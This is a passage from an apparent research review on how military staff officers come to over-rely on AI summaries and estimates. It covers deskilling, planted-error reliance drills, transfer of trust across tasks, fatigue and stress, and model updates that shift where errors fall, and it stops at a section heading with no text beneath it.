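A complacent officer can still find the missing condition if asked to look, but after a year of reading summaries instead of plans, she may lose that ability. Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in automated plants. When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. But they are out of practice because the automation has been doing the work.

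Recent experiments with AI systems have begun to measure this loss. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. The decline was mostly on fake items.

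The decline may reflect a short-lived effect of having just talked to the chatbot, because participants also judged items alone before each conversation, and those scores did not change significantly over the month. Each unaided test used only four new items, so one answer moved a person's score by 25 percentage points.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, provide stronger evidence of causation because they randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot, and then on three more without help. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

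The way the researchers excluded weak participants may explain part of that gap. People who could not do fractions were more likely to remain in the sample if they had the chatbot to answer for them. A second experiment used a pretest to remove this bias, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. When participants in the second experiment later worked alone, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. All of this happened within about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately after the help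 ended. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern for reading comprehension, which is closer to the officer's work than fractions are.

A lower score after the tool is removed does not always mean that the person has changed. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about research on AI assistance in general. Someone who loses a calculator will do sums more slowly even if their arithmetic is as good as ever. To show that using the tool caused a loss, researchers need to compare its users with similar people with a different history, as Liu and colleagues did.

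Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss studies with mixed findings on how people perform without AI after using it. Observational evidence suggests that after doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopy, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it. In another study, people wrote better on their own after practising with AI. Medical trainees who had received an AI system's advice later repeated its systematic errors when working without it, although they did slightly better on the kinds of case it had got right.

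The last result is especially worrying for anyone who relies on a human check, because an officer who learns from the model which conditions belong in a summary may overlook the ones it leaves out when she reads the plan herself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, argues that a reviewer's independence from a machine declines with exposure to it and needs deliberate protection.

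A unit can tell the two problems apart by giving the officer a plan without a summary and plenty of time to list the conditions. If she finds them all but misses errors in her daily work, she is probably complacent. If she cannot find them, reminding her to check will not help.

### Planting errors in daily work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their normal work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI system's output and checks whether the user rejects it. The organisation can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues show that a hidden instruction made one model give a confident wrong answer to a medical question it normally answered correctly. They compare the method with the fake scam emails that companies send to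 test their employees.

If a unit plants one error in every 50 summaries, an officer who reads ten a day will encounter about one planted error a week. Five of every 200 summaries are now wrong instead of one, so she finds an error for every 200 minutes of checking rather than every 17 hours. That makes checking feel much more worthwhile, but finding a real error still takes 17 hours because planted errors don't make real ones more common. Drills therefore make sense for work in which the stakes already justify checking, but elsewhere they would train people to waste time.

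Drills also measure over-reliance, which ordinary work seldom does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes missed planted errors as direct evidence that a user's judgment has degraded. But weekly drills provide little information about any one person. If an officer catches seven of ten planted errors in ten weeks, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Twenty officers would face 200 planted errors in the same period, enough for a commander to estimate how well the unit as a whole is checking.

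Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. An officer who has lost the ability to read a plan properly would not meet that definition, since she would do no better without the model. To detect lost ability, a unit should count every planted error she accepts and also test her without the model.

Someone could act on a planted error, so Hunter and colleagues advise managers to assess the risk beforehand, keep drills away from emergencies and correct any harm afterward. They also suggest letting some users suspend drills. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. For a brigade staff, the software could reveal the error as soon as the officer accepts the summary, before the summary reaches anyone else. Even so, a unit in combat would have good reason to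 stop planting errors.

Drills have other drawbacks that are harder to contain. People may become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment, or turn to AI tools that their organisation doesn't monitor. They may also start rejecting good outputs, so a unit that runs drills should track under-reliance too. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill, a gentle response at first, such as telling the user what they missed, and a course for those who keep missing errors.

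Hunter and colleagues outline experiments that could test reliance drills but report no trial of the drills. The nearest support comes from the Berlin laboratory, where a single wrong diagnosis at the start of work kept students checking carefully for two hours. No one knows whether a planted error each week would keep staff alert for a year. Officers might learn to recognise the planted errors, which would improve their scores without making them any better at finding real ones.

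Seeded-error drills can expose a lost ability, but practice without the model is more likely to restore it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends both, and also recommends that people form their own judgment before they see the machine's. An officer could combine unaided practice with judging first by reading one plan a week in full and listing its conditions before she opens the model's summary. Comparing her list with the summary would also show whether she has begun to leave out the same things as the model.

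## Whether a lesson learned on one task reaches another

An officer trained only to check an AI model's summaries may be posted to the logistics cell, where she uses the same model to estimate how much fuel the brigade will burn in three days. Her training may have given her a skill that also works on fuel estimates, such as tracing a claim back to its source. It may also have left her believing that the model is usually right, which was true for summaries but will mislead her if the model is often wrong about fuel.

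### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new situation closely resembles the trained one and "far" when the two seem unrelated. Repairing this year's version of a familiar engine is near transfer for a mechanic, while using chess strategy in a business negotiation is far transfer for a chess player.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, describe nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what people learned: the kind of skill, the change in performance that a test looks for, and how much people have to remember for themselves. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time since training, the purpose of the activity, the other people involved, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. They argue that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided because studies differ on so many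 of these dimensions.

A skill that carries over to a new subject may not carry over from an exercise to an operation, and vice versa. When the officer moves from summaries to fuel estimates, the subject changes, but she may keep the same desk and colleagues. An operation covers the same subject as the exercise, but the place, the purpose and usually the time since training are different.

### How a belief about the model carries over

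Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people start afresh when they use a familiar AI system for a new task. They recruited 240 US adults online to work with one simulated assistant on three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each participant completed ten rounds per task, making 7,200 rounds across the study. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

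Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher on the next, or about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. These beliefs also affected how much participants relied on the AI, since those who thought it more accurate handed it more of the questions.

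Part of this link may come from some people being optimistic about AI in general. The 3-point estimate adjusts for lasting differences between people, but perhaps not completely. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence of cause. People whose previous task had a more accurate AI started the next one with more favorable beliefs about the AI, but the earlier AI's actual accuracy predicted nothing further once the analysis included what people believed.

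Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That standard seems too demanding, because participants could not have known that the three accuracy levels were unrelated. Someone who finds a model inaccurate at one task has some reason to be wary of it at the next. Carry-over is harmful when the model's accuracy differs between tasks more than the user expects.

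Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire initially believed the AI was slightly more accurate than other participants did. A reliance course that teaches general AI literacy should therefore also teach students which tasks the model does badly.

### The officer's move to logistics

Suppose that after months of good summaries, the officer believes the model is right 95% of the time. A colleague who has used it for a harder kind of summary believes it is right 65% of the time. If they are otherwise alike, this 30-point difference would make the officer's starting belief about how often the model's fuel estimates are right 9 to 13 points higher than her colleague's. Say she starts at 70% and he starts at 60%, while only 40% of the fuel estimates are right.

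Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person revises beliefs, gives the change after each result:

change = (result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 1 if the estimate was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of results seen so far, including this one, and n is the number of results the starting belief is worth. If n is 10 and the first fuel estimate is wrong, the officer's belief should change by (0 − 0.70) ÷ 11, or about −6 points, from 70% to 64%. Participants in the experiment changed their beliefs in the right direction but by only about half as much as the rule requires. At that rate, the officer's belief would fall only to 67%.

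The next table shows both officers after ten fuel estimates, four of which were right.

| | Officer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 70% | 60% |
| After ten results, by Bayes' rule | 55% | 50% |
| After ten results, at half that rate | 62.5% | 55% |

The officer is still 22.5 points too optimistic. Her experience with summaries explains only 7.5 of those points, since her colleague is too optimistic by 15 points as well. A briefing on the model's accuracy at logistics would help both of them.

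The effect on the officer's checking depends on the stakes. At the true error rate of 60%, an hour-long check that catches every error saves time on average if an error would waste more than 1 hour 40 minutes. At her starting belief about the error rate, she would check only if an error would waste more than 3 hours 20 minutes, while her colleague's threshold would be 2 hours 30 minutes. Both would check the fuel for a river crossing. Because of the carry-over, she would skip some checks that he would make on less important work.

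The same shift in belief affects checking more when people already think the model is usually right. If a user's estimate of the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the perceived chance of an error halves, so an error has to be twice as harmful before a check seems worthwhile.

### When distrust spreads

Bad experiences carry over too. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw a made-up question with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and immediately learned the result.

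In one version, the questions were about either mathematics or trivia, and the AI gave a run of confidently wrong answers on only one of the two. Afterward, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the loss of trust carried over to the type without those errors.

Some of that caution was reasonable. Participants judged answers partly by the AI's stated confidence, and if that figure is misleading on mathematics, it may be on trivia too. But losing trust can also cost people money. In a version with only one kind of question, people who saw five confidently wrong answers near the start bet less for the rest of the session. They then earned about 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who had not seen those answers.

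The sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. If the effect does last, a few absurd fuel estimates could lead the officer to reject sound summaries. A course that plants many errors in one task should therefore also measure under-reliance in the other tasks.

People apply what they learn about a model in one subject to some subjects more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, discuss an earlier study in which people used a model's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. They suggest that people see ability in mathematics as more closely related to ability in physics than to ability in literature. By that reasoning, an officer might apply her experience with a model's fuel estimates to its ammunition estimates, but not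 to its translations.

### Judging a model by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems and found that its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, although difficulty affected their predictions for the AI only about half as much as for a human. They also lost more confidence in the AI after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

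That model is long out of date, but the finding concerns people's expectations. An officer who watches a model condense forty pages of reports in seconds may assume that it can also add up the fuel for a convoy, because she would find the addition easier than the summary.

Seeing results does not always correct this assumption. In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI. They knew whether each problem came from the easy or the hard set, and after each decision they learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented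 it as a black box.

The size of that difference is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. Still, a school could easily copy the black-box approach by describing the model as software with a separate error rate for each task, instead of as a capable assistant.

Errors that look strange to a human can also put people off a useful system. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, parents saw answers that other parents had rated equally useless, but some of the answers misread the question in a more understandable way than others. Of the parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. For an officer, however, the more understandable error may be more dangerous, because a plausible fuel figure that leaves out one battalion is easier to accept than an absurd one.

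### The best evidence that a skill can transfer

None of these experiments tested whether training in judging AI outputs on one task improves judgment on another. The closest comparison is again training against cognitive biases. Korteling and colleagues set a strict test for transfer, in which people must behave better outside the subject and conditions of their training without knowing that anyone is measuring their behavior.

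Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether a lesson carried over to another task at a business school in Paris. Students played a computer game about a missing neighbour and corporate fraud, which taught them to look for evidence against their first idea. Before or after the game, they solved a case in a regular class about a racing team deciding whether to compete in cold weather. Nobody told them the case was connected to the game.

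The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The payoffs seemed to favour racing, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Of the 108 students who had not yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had trained.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, the reduction was 13.4 percentage points, or about 19% of the untrained figure. The article originally reported 29%, but its current abstract gives 19%, which matches the data.

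The students also took tests on two other biases covered by the game, in a format closer to its practice questions. The training effects on those tests were d = 0.50 and d = 0.63. The effect on the racing case, converted to the same scale, was about 0.33, roughly half to two thirds as large. This comparison is only a rough measure of transfer because the tests and the case involved different biases.

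Students chose their training sessions from a schedule rather than being assigned at random, so better decision makers may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for grades and test scores, and by comparing only students who trained within a few days of the case. Among students who trained within three days of it, 48.0% of those who trained before the case chose to race, against 72.7% of those who trained after it. These checks make the result more credible, but only a randomised experiment could establish that the training caused the difference.

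The evidence that the benefit lasted is weaker. Among students who trained 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who trained about six or seven weeks before. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 57 students were in the later group. The figures are consistent both with no fading and with the loss of the whole benefit.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. The game seems to have made them less eager to defend the attractive option, but not much better at finding evidence against it. A staff officer also needs to be able to find that evidence, because she can doubt a summary without knowing which condition is missing.

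More recent studies offer some support. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 minutes of training to students and to more than half of one European country's national risk analysts. Both groups then showed less bias on questions about national risks and on questions about unrelated subjects. But they took the second test the same day, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

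*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports large effects (above d = 0.80) that lasted at least 16 months. The training was a college class, which takes far more time than a single session of a game. Neither study tested reliance on AI, so a school that expects its summary course to improve judgment of fuel estimates should test officers on fuel estimates.

### From the exercise to the operation

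Even when the task stays the same, an operation differs from an exercise. On operations, officers seldom learn the right answers, their mistakes have real consequences, and they no longer have an assessment to remind them to check.

The Paris experiment avoided the last of these differences, because the students used their training without a reminder. But they were still solving a written case as a classroom exercise, and a bad choice could not cause a real engine to fail.

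The effect of real stakes on transfer remains largely untested. Dhuliawala and colleagues let people risk 10 cents at a time, and Biswas and colleagues paid a bonus of up to £3. In both experiments, the penalty for trusting wrong advice was about the same as for rejecting good advice. A logistics officer loses much more by accepting a fuel estimate that is too low than by rejecting a good one and recalculating it. That might make her check more than she did in training, but we can't tell from these experiments.

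Biswas and colleagues built each travel problem so that only one itinerary was correct, and they say that tasks without verifiable answers still need study. If the brigade carries out the plan, a fuel estimate can at least be compared with the fuel it actually burns.

Researchers have tested missing feedback only in part. In Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-decision experiment, participants learned the result of the option they chose, but not what the result of the other would have been. Similarly, an officer who stops using the model for fuel never learns whether it has become good at the task. But the participants in the experiment still received a clear result after every decision.

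Without results, the officer has no reason to revise the 70% belief she brought from summaries. She may even become more confident if she takes silence as success. If nobody complains about her first ten fuel estimates and she counts them all as right, Bayes' rule would raise her belief to 85%. If she updated at half that rate, it would reach 77.5%, although the model is right only 40% of the time.

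A school could measure how much its course depends on feedback. During an exercise, it could randomly assign half the officers to see the correct answer after each output and the other half to wait until the end of the week. Before the second group gets the answers, both groups would review a new set of outputs containing planted errors, without being told it is a test. If the officers without feedback accept many more of the wrong outputs, the school's usual exercise results probably overstate how well officers will do in operations.

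## Time pressure, fatigue and combat stress

An officer who remembers her training and is working on a familiar kind of plan may still be unable to use that training in a headquarters under attack. Driskell and Johnston's *Stress Exposure Training* cites an experiment in which training under normal conditions improved people's decisions under those conditions but not under time pressure.

Time pressure, fatigue and threat can each stop people from using a skill they have, but in different ways. A deadline takes away the time needed to check the model's output. Lack of sleep leaves them that time but may make them less watchful, or more willing to let the model decide. Danger narrows their attention and favours whatever response they have practised most.

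### Checking against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers suggesting a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

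| When people saw the AI's answer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| At once | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| After giving their own answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

Among people who saw the AI's answer at once, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 points but lowered scores by only 3, partly because a second-best medicine earned half marks. Without the AI, people's scores fell by 15 points under the timer, so relying on the advice was a sensible way to save time on most puzzles. It would also be sensible for an officer who would otherwise have to brief the commander on a plan she has not read. The danger is that hurried people also accept the few claims where an error would do serious harm.

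Under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice relied on bad advice less often than those who saw it immediately, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. The delay seems most worthwhile for people who tend to over-rely on AI. In an exploratory analysis of a group that received a mix of formats, these people scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's answer immediately and 70% when they answered first.

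A deadline can make people rely on the AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. Giving them less time for that last step usually reduced their reliance on the AI, presumably because they stuck with their own answers. That explanation doesn't apply to an officer who reads the summary before forming her own answer.

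Individual differences were fairly stable within a session. Swaroop and colleagues divided people into two groups by how much they over-relied, and behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the last ten, with or without the timer. A smaller experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without the timer. A person's over-reliance in the first block predicted over-reliance in the other three only if the first block had a timer, although the comparison for people who started without one included only 41 people and could have missed a weak link. A school that wants to know which officers will over-rely under time pressure should therefore test them under time pressure.

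In the smaller experiment, people who had worked against the timer kept working in much the same way after it was removed, which also suggests that haste can become a habit. The sessions lasted 20 minutes, so they can't show whether a week of crisis would change how an officer checks summaries in the quiet month afterward.

### Checking without sleep

One might expect tired people to rely more on a machine's output. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, for example, describes clinicians as least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid is usually reliable and they are handling several tasks at once near the end of a shift.

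The Berlin laboratory that ran the life-support simulations found the opposite. It tested 32 engineering students in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The experimenters told them the diagnostic aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students tested during the day accepted it, compared with 1 of the 16 tested at night.

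At night, the students also opened more of the readings they needed (97%, compared with 92% by day) and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated by taking more care. This took more effort, by their own ratings, and slowed their responses to a second task. The researchers suggest that people may compensate in this way only when the overall workload is low. At four in the morning, an officer with a full message queue might check the summary and neglect the messages, or do the reverse.

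Lack of sleep caused more trouble when the aid was switched off. Students who had used a version that also carried out repairs were then much slower to deal with faults by hand at night than by day. A staff that has drafted all night with a model may be similarly slow if the network then fails.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested people much more like the officer. The 36 participants were active-duty US military personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. They searched sonar images while software circled possible targets, and they accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates that stayed the same throughout.

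| | Rested | About 18 hours awake | About 24 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted (over-reliance) | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected (under-reliance) | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Confidence in their own false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Neither under-reliance nor over-reliance clearly increased with time awake. The data favour no change in under-reliance by almost 10 to 1, but they support change and no change about equally for over-reliance. Practice may also have hidden some of the harm from fatigue, because the tired sessions always came last. Smith and colleagues think expertise and learning probably explain the steady performance better than the software does, because similar personnel in an earlier study maintained their performance just as well without it.

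Their participants did become worse at judging their own work. By the end, they were more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections had not changed. If a commander asks a tired officer how sure she is about a summary, her answer will therefore be less useful than if she were rested. Trust also fell, though participants kept accepting and rejecting cues at roughly the same rates.

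### What danger does to attention

Driskell and Johnston describe narrowed attention under stress as one of the better established findings in the field. People under stress search less, notice less at the edge of their task and tend to repeat familiar responses. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet approaching Miami became so absorbed in a landing gear light that had not come on that they flew the aircraft into the Everglades. An officer reading a model's summary under stress may similarly overlook the annexes, which are at the edge of that task.

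Having a second officer read the summary may help less than the commander expects, because under stress she might concentrate on her own briefing and only glance at it. In an experiment that Driskell and Johnston describe, three-person teams made decisions together under normal or high stress. Stressed members thought less about the team's task and more about their own part in it, and teams that lost a shared view of the task performed worse. Teams that had practised teamwork skills in a realistic simulation kept a broader view and performed better under stress.

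Because stress favours familiar responses, armies drill soldiers until the right response is automatic. In one study of soldiers taking apart and reassembling a machine gun, those who had practised beyond the required standard made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than those who had not. But heavy drill can also make people keep using a response after it has stopped being correct. An officer who has drilled only the habit of opening annexes may open them and miss a condition in the main text.

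The FAA's *Stressors, Stress Mitigation, and Recovery in Air Traffic Control Training* (2026) calls for research on training that would help air traffic controllers judge when to try a new strategy and when to use one they already know.

There is much less evidence about real danger than about deadlines. The laboratory experiments that Driskell and Johnston describe mostly used noise, time limits and extra tasks, which are mild compared with incoming fire. Support for realistic practice does come from American soldiers who had fought in Italy and North Africa. When researchers asked them what training they had lacked, their most common answer was training under realistic battle conditions.

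### Stress exposure training

Driskell and Johnston recommend training for stress in three phases. In the first, trainees learn what the stressful setting will be like, how they are likely to feel and what they can do about it. In one experiment, people given such information before a high-stress decision task made fewer errors than people given only general instructions. In this phase, trainers might warn the officer that she will feel she has no time for the annexes just when they matter most.

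The trainee would then learn the skills, such as returning her attention to the task after an interruption, and practise the check until she can do it reliably in a quiet room. Instructors would add the stressors only in the last phase, because strong stress early in a course can interfere with learning the skill. They would begin with a loose deadline and build up to a tight one with radio traffic and interruptions. Trainees also need to succeed during practice, or the training may not work.

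A course can't reproduce every strain of an operation, so it matters whether the benefits of training carry over to new conditions. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, measured performance before training, after it, and again after changing either the stressor or the task. Some people trained under noise and then worked under time pressure, and others did the reverse. In a second experiment, the stressor stayed the same but people switched to a task their training had not covered. Performance improved and self-reported stress fell after training, and both benefits remained after each kind of change.

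This finding is more encouraging than the research on beliefs about AI, in which experience with one task partly misled people on the next. Trainees may have learned something general, such as how to keep their attention on the work. However, both stressors were applied in a laboratory, and performing a task well under noise is different from spotting bad advice.

McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, randomly assigned 30 people who had never flown to learn flying skills in a simulator with or without stress training. Those who had the stress training then flew a real aircraft better under stress than those who had not. The flight was still far from combat, but the benefit carried over from a simulator to a setting where mistakes could cause injury.

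### The US Navy after the Vincennes

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, after its commander mistook the aircraft for a threat. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) traces TADMUS, the Navy's research programme on such decisions, to that incident and to one involving USS Stark. The Stark's commander had judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and the attack that followed killed members of the crew. Training that only made crews more suspicious would have made errors like the Stark's less likely but errors like the Vincennes's more likely.

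Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, report that the first seven years of the TADMUS programme showed separate benefits from training and from a computer system that helped commanders assess threats. The full training would have taken a crew about twelve and a half hours. For a final experiment, the Navy cut it to five and a half, with two and a half hours of computer lessons on decision making, half an hour on teamwork and two and a half hours of simulated air defence. The designers prioritised decision making and teamwork over stress management, which accounted for only 11 of the 77 learning objectives they identified.

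The simulated scenarios let crews settle hard questions before they had to answer them quickly. For example, the rules of engagement required a crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, a hostile aircraft could often fire before leaving that airspace. After each run, the team could replay the scenario, pause it at that moment and plan what to do next time.

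The final experiment was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the decision aid with eight that had neither, so it could not show how much each contributed. The planned measures covered the speed and accuracy of decisions, teamwork and workload, but not whether teams noticed when the aid was wrong. The programme is a good model for teaching decisions under stress but offers little direct evidence about reliance.

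### A short check for written advice

The experiments on AI advice used tasks that people could check in seconds, such as the alien puzzles, where everything they needed was on the screen. The tired students in Berlin spent about 23 seconds on each diagnosis at night instead of 20. If an officer lengthened a five-minute check in the same proportion, she would need almost 50 extra seconds per summary, which a deadline might not allow. None of these experiments combined lost sleep with a strict deadline, so the extra care that tired people took may disappear when they are also in a hurry.

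Fluent writing may make matters worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people are more likely to accept a language model's recommendation uncritically when it is coherent, because it saves them the effort of working out another interpretation. Saving that effort would be especially tempting to someone with little time.

One answer is to teach a shorter check for use under pressure. A short check on every summary catches more errors than a full check on some of them when

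(share of errors the short check catches) ÷ (minutes it takes) > (share the full check catches) ÷ (minutes it takes)

Suppose an officer receives five summaries ten minutes before a briefing. A full check catches 90% of errors but takes five minutes, so she has time for only two. If every summary is equally likely to be wrong, she will catch 36% of the errors on average. A two-minute check on all five is better if it catches more than 36%. If two of the summaries carry nearly all the risk, she should check those two in full instead.

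Driskell and Johnston report that, in a realistic decision task, people trained to consider few options and decide quickly did better than people trained to search systematically and compare alternatives. This gives some support for simpler routines, but the task didn't test how people verify text, so a short routine for checking text still needs its own test.

A short check must also look for what the summary leaves out. Tracing each claim to its source can expose a false load limit but not a missing condition, because there is no claim to trace. For a river crossing, the officer could ask what would stop the column and look up the answers in the plan, starting with whether the bridge can carry tanks. Her unit could write such questions for each kind of plan during quiet periods, as the Navy's crews planned their responses between runs. The unit would need to review the list regularly, since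 an officer under stress is unlikely to look for anything that isn't on it.

A school could compare the two checks by giving officers summaries with planted errors, with and without a deadline, after a normal night and after a night on duty. Results from officers who were both tired and hurried would be the most informative.

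## When a model update changes where the errors fall

A rested officer with plenty of time can follow her training exactly and still accept a wrong summary if the developer has changed the model since her course. In one version of the bridge incident, the model's omissions had moved from the annexes, which she checked, to the main text.

### What counts as a version change

A user can tell little from the product's name about whether the model has changed. A language model service has several parts, and the developer or the office that runs it can change any of them without renaming the product.

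| Part of the service | What it does | How a change could move the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which shape all its answers | A retrained model reads annexes well but skips conditions in the main text |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that reach the model before the user's question | A new instruction to stay under one page squeezes out conditions |
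| Retrieval | Software that finds documents and passes them to the model | The engineers' annex no longer reaches the model |
| Filters | Software that blocks or edits questions and answers | A stricter filter removes ammunition figures |
| Routing | Software that chooses which of several models answers | Short requests go to a cheaper model with different weaknesses |

For reliance training, a version change is any change to the service that could alter its answers to the same question. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a claim about reliability should name the version and the conditions of use, because a configuration change can invalidate earlier evidence. A course record containing only "trained on ChatGPT" would not meet that standard.

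A different answer does not prove that the service has changed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same version can include a condition in one answer and omit it in the next. But a service can also change substantially while keeping the same name. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

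### The compatibility score

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes how people learn this boundary through experience and use it to decide when to accept the system's advice. The paper imagines a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and her experience gives her no reason to start checking its predictions for them.

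Their compatibility score measures how many of the old version's right answers survive an update:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A compatible update adds no errors on cases the old version got right, so it scores 100%. Other researchers call each such error a negative flip.

Suppose a staff asks a model 100 questions, 15 of them about annexes. The old version gets all 15 wrong and the other 85 right. The officer checks every answer about an annex and always finds the error. The new version gets only three of the annex questions wrong, but it also gets five of the others wrong.

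| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the model | 85 | 92 |
| Errors on annex questions, which she checks | 15 | 3 |
| Errors on other questions, which she accepts | 0 | 5 |
| Right answers after her checks | 100 | 95 |

Compatibility is 80 ÷ 85, or 94%. The model's accuracy has risen from 85% to 92%, but the accuracy of the officer who keeps her old rule has fallen from 100% to 95%. Her over-reliance has risen from none of the model's 15 wrong answers to five of its eight, or 63%, although her behavior hasn't changed.

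Her old rule still has some use. The new version gets 20% of annex questions wrong, compared with about 6% of the others, so if she has time for only 15 checks and knows nothing else, she should keep checking annexes. She could do better if someone found out what the five new errors have in common. If they all occurred among ten questions about load limits, checking those ten instead of the annexes would give her 97 right answers with five fewer checks.

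A compatibility score does not measure how much harm an update will do. The score is 94% whether the five new errors concern leave schedules or the strength of a bridge. It also counts new errors that a user would catch anyway. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues define a narrower standard for one person, called local compatibility. An update meets it if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it.

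### How people respond to an update

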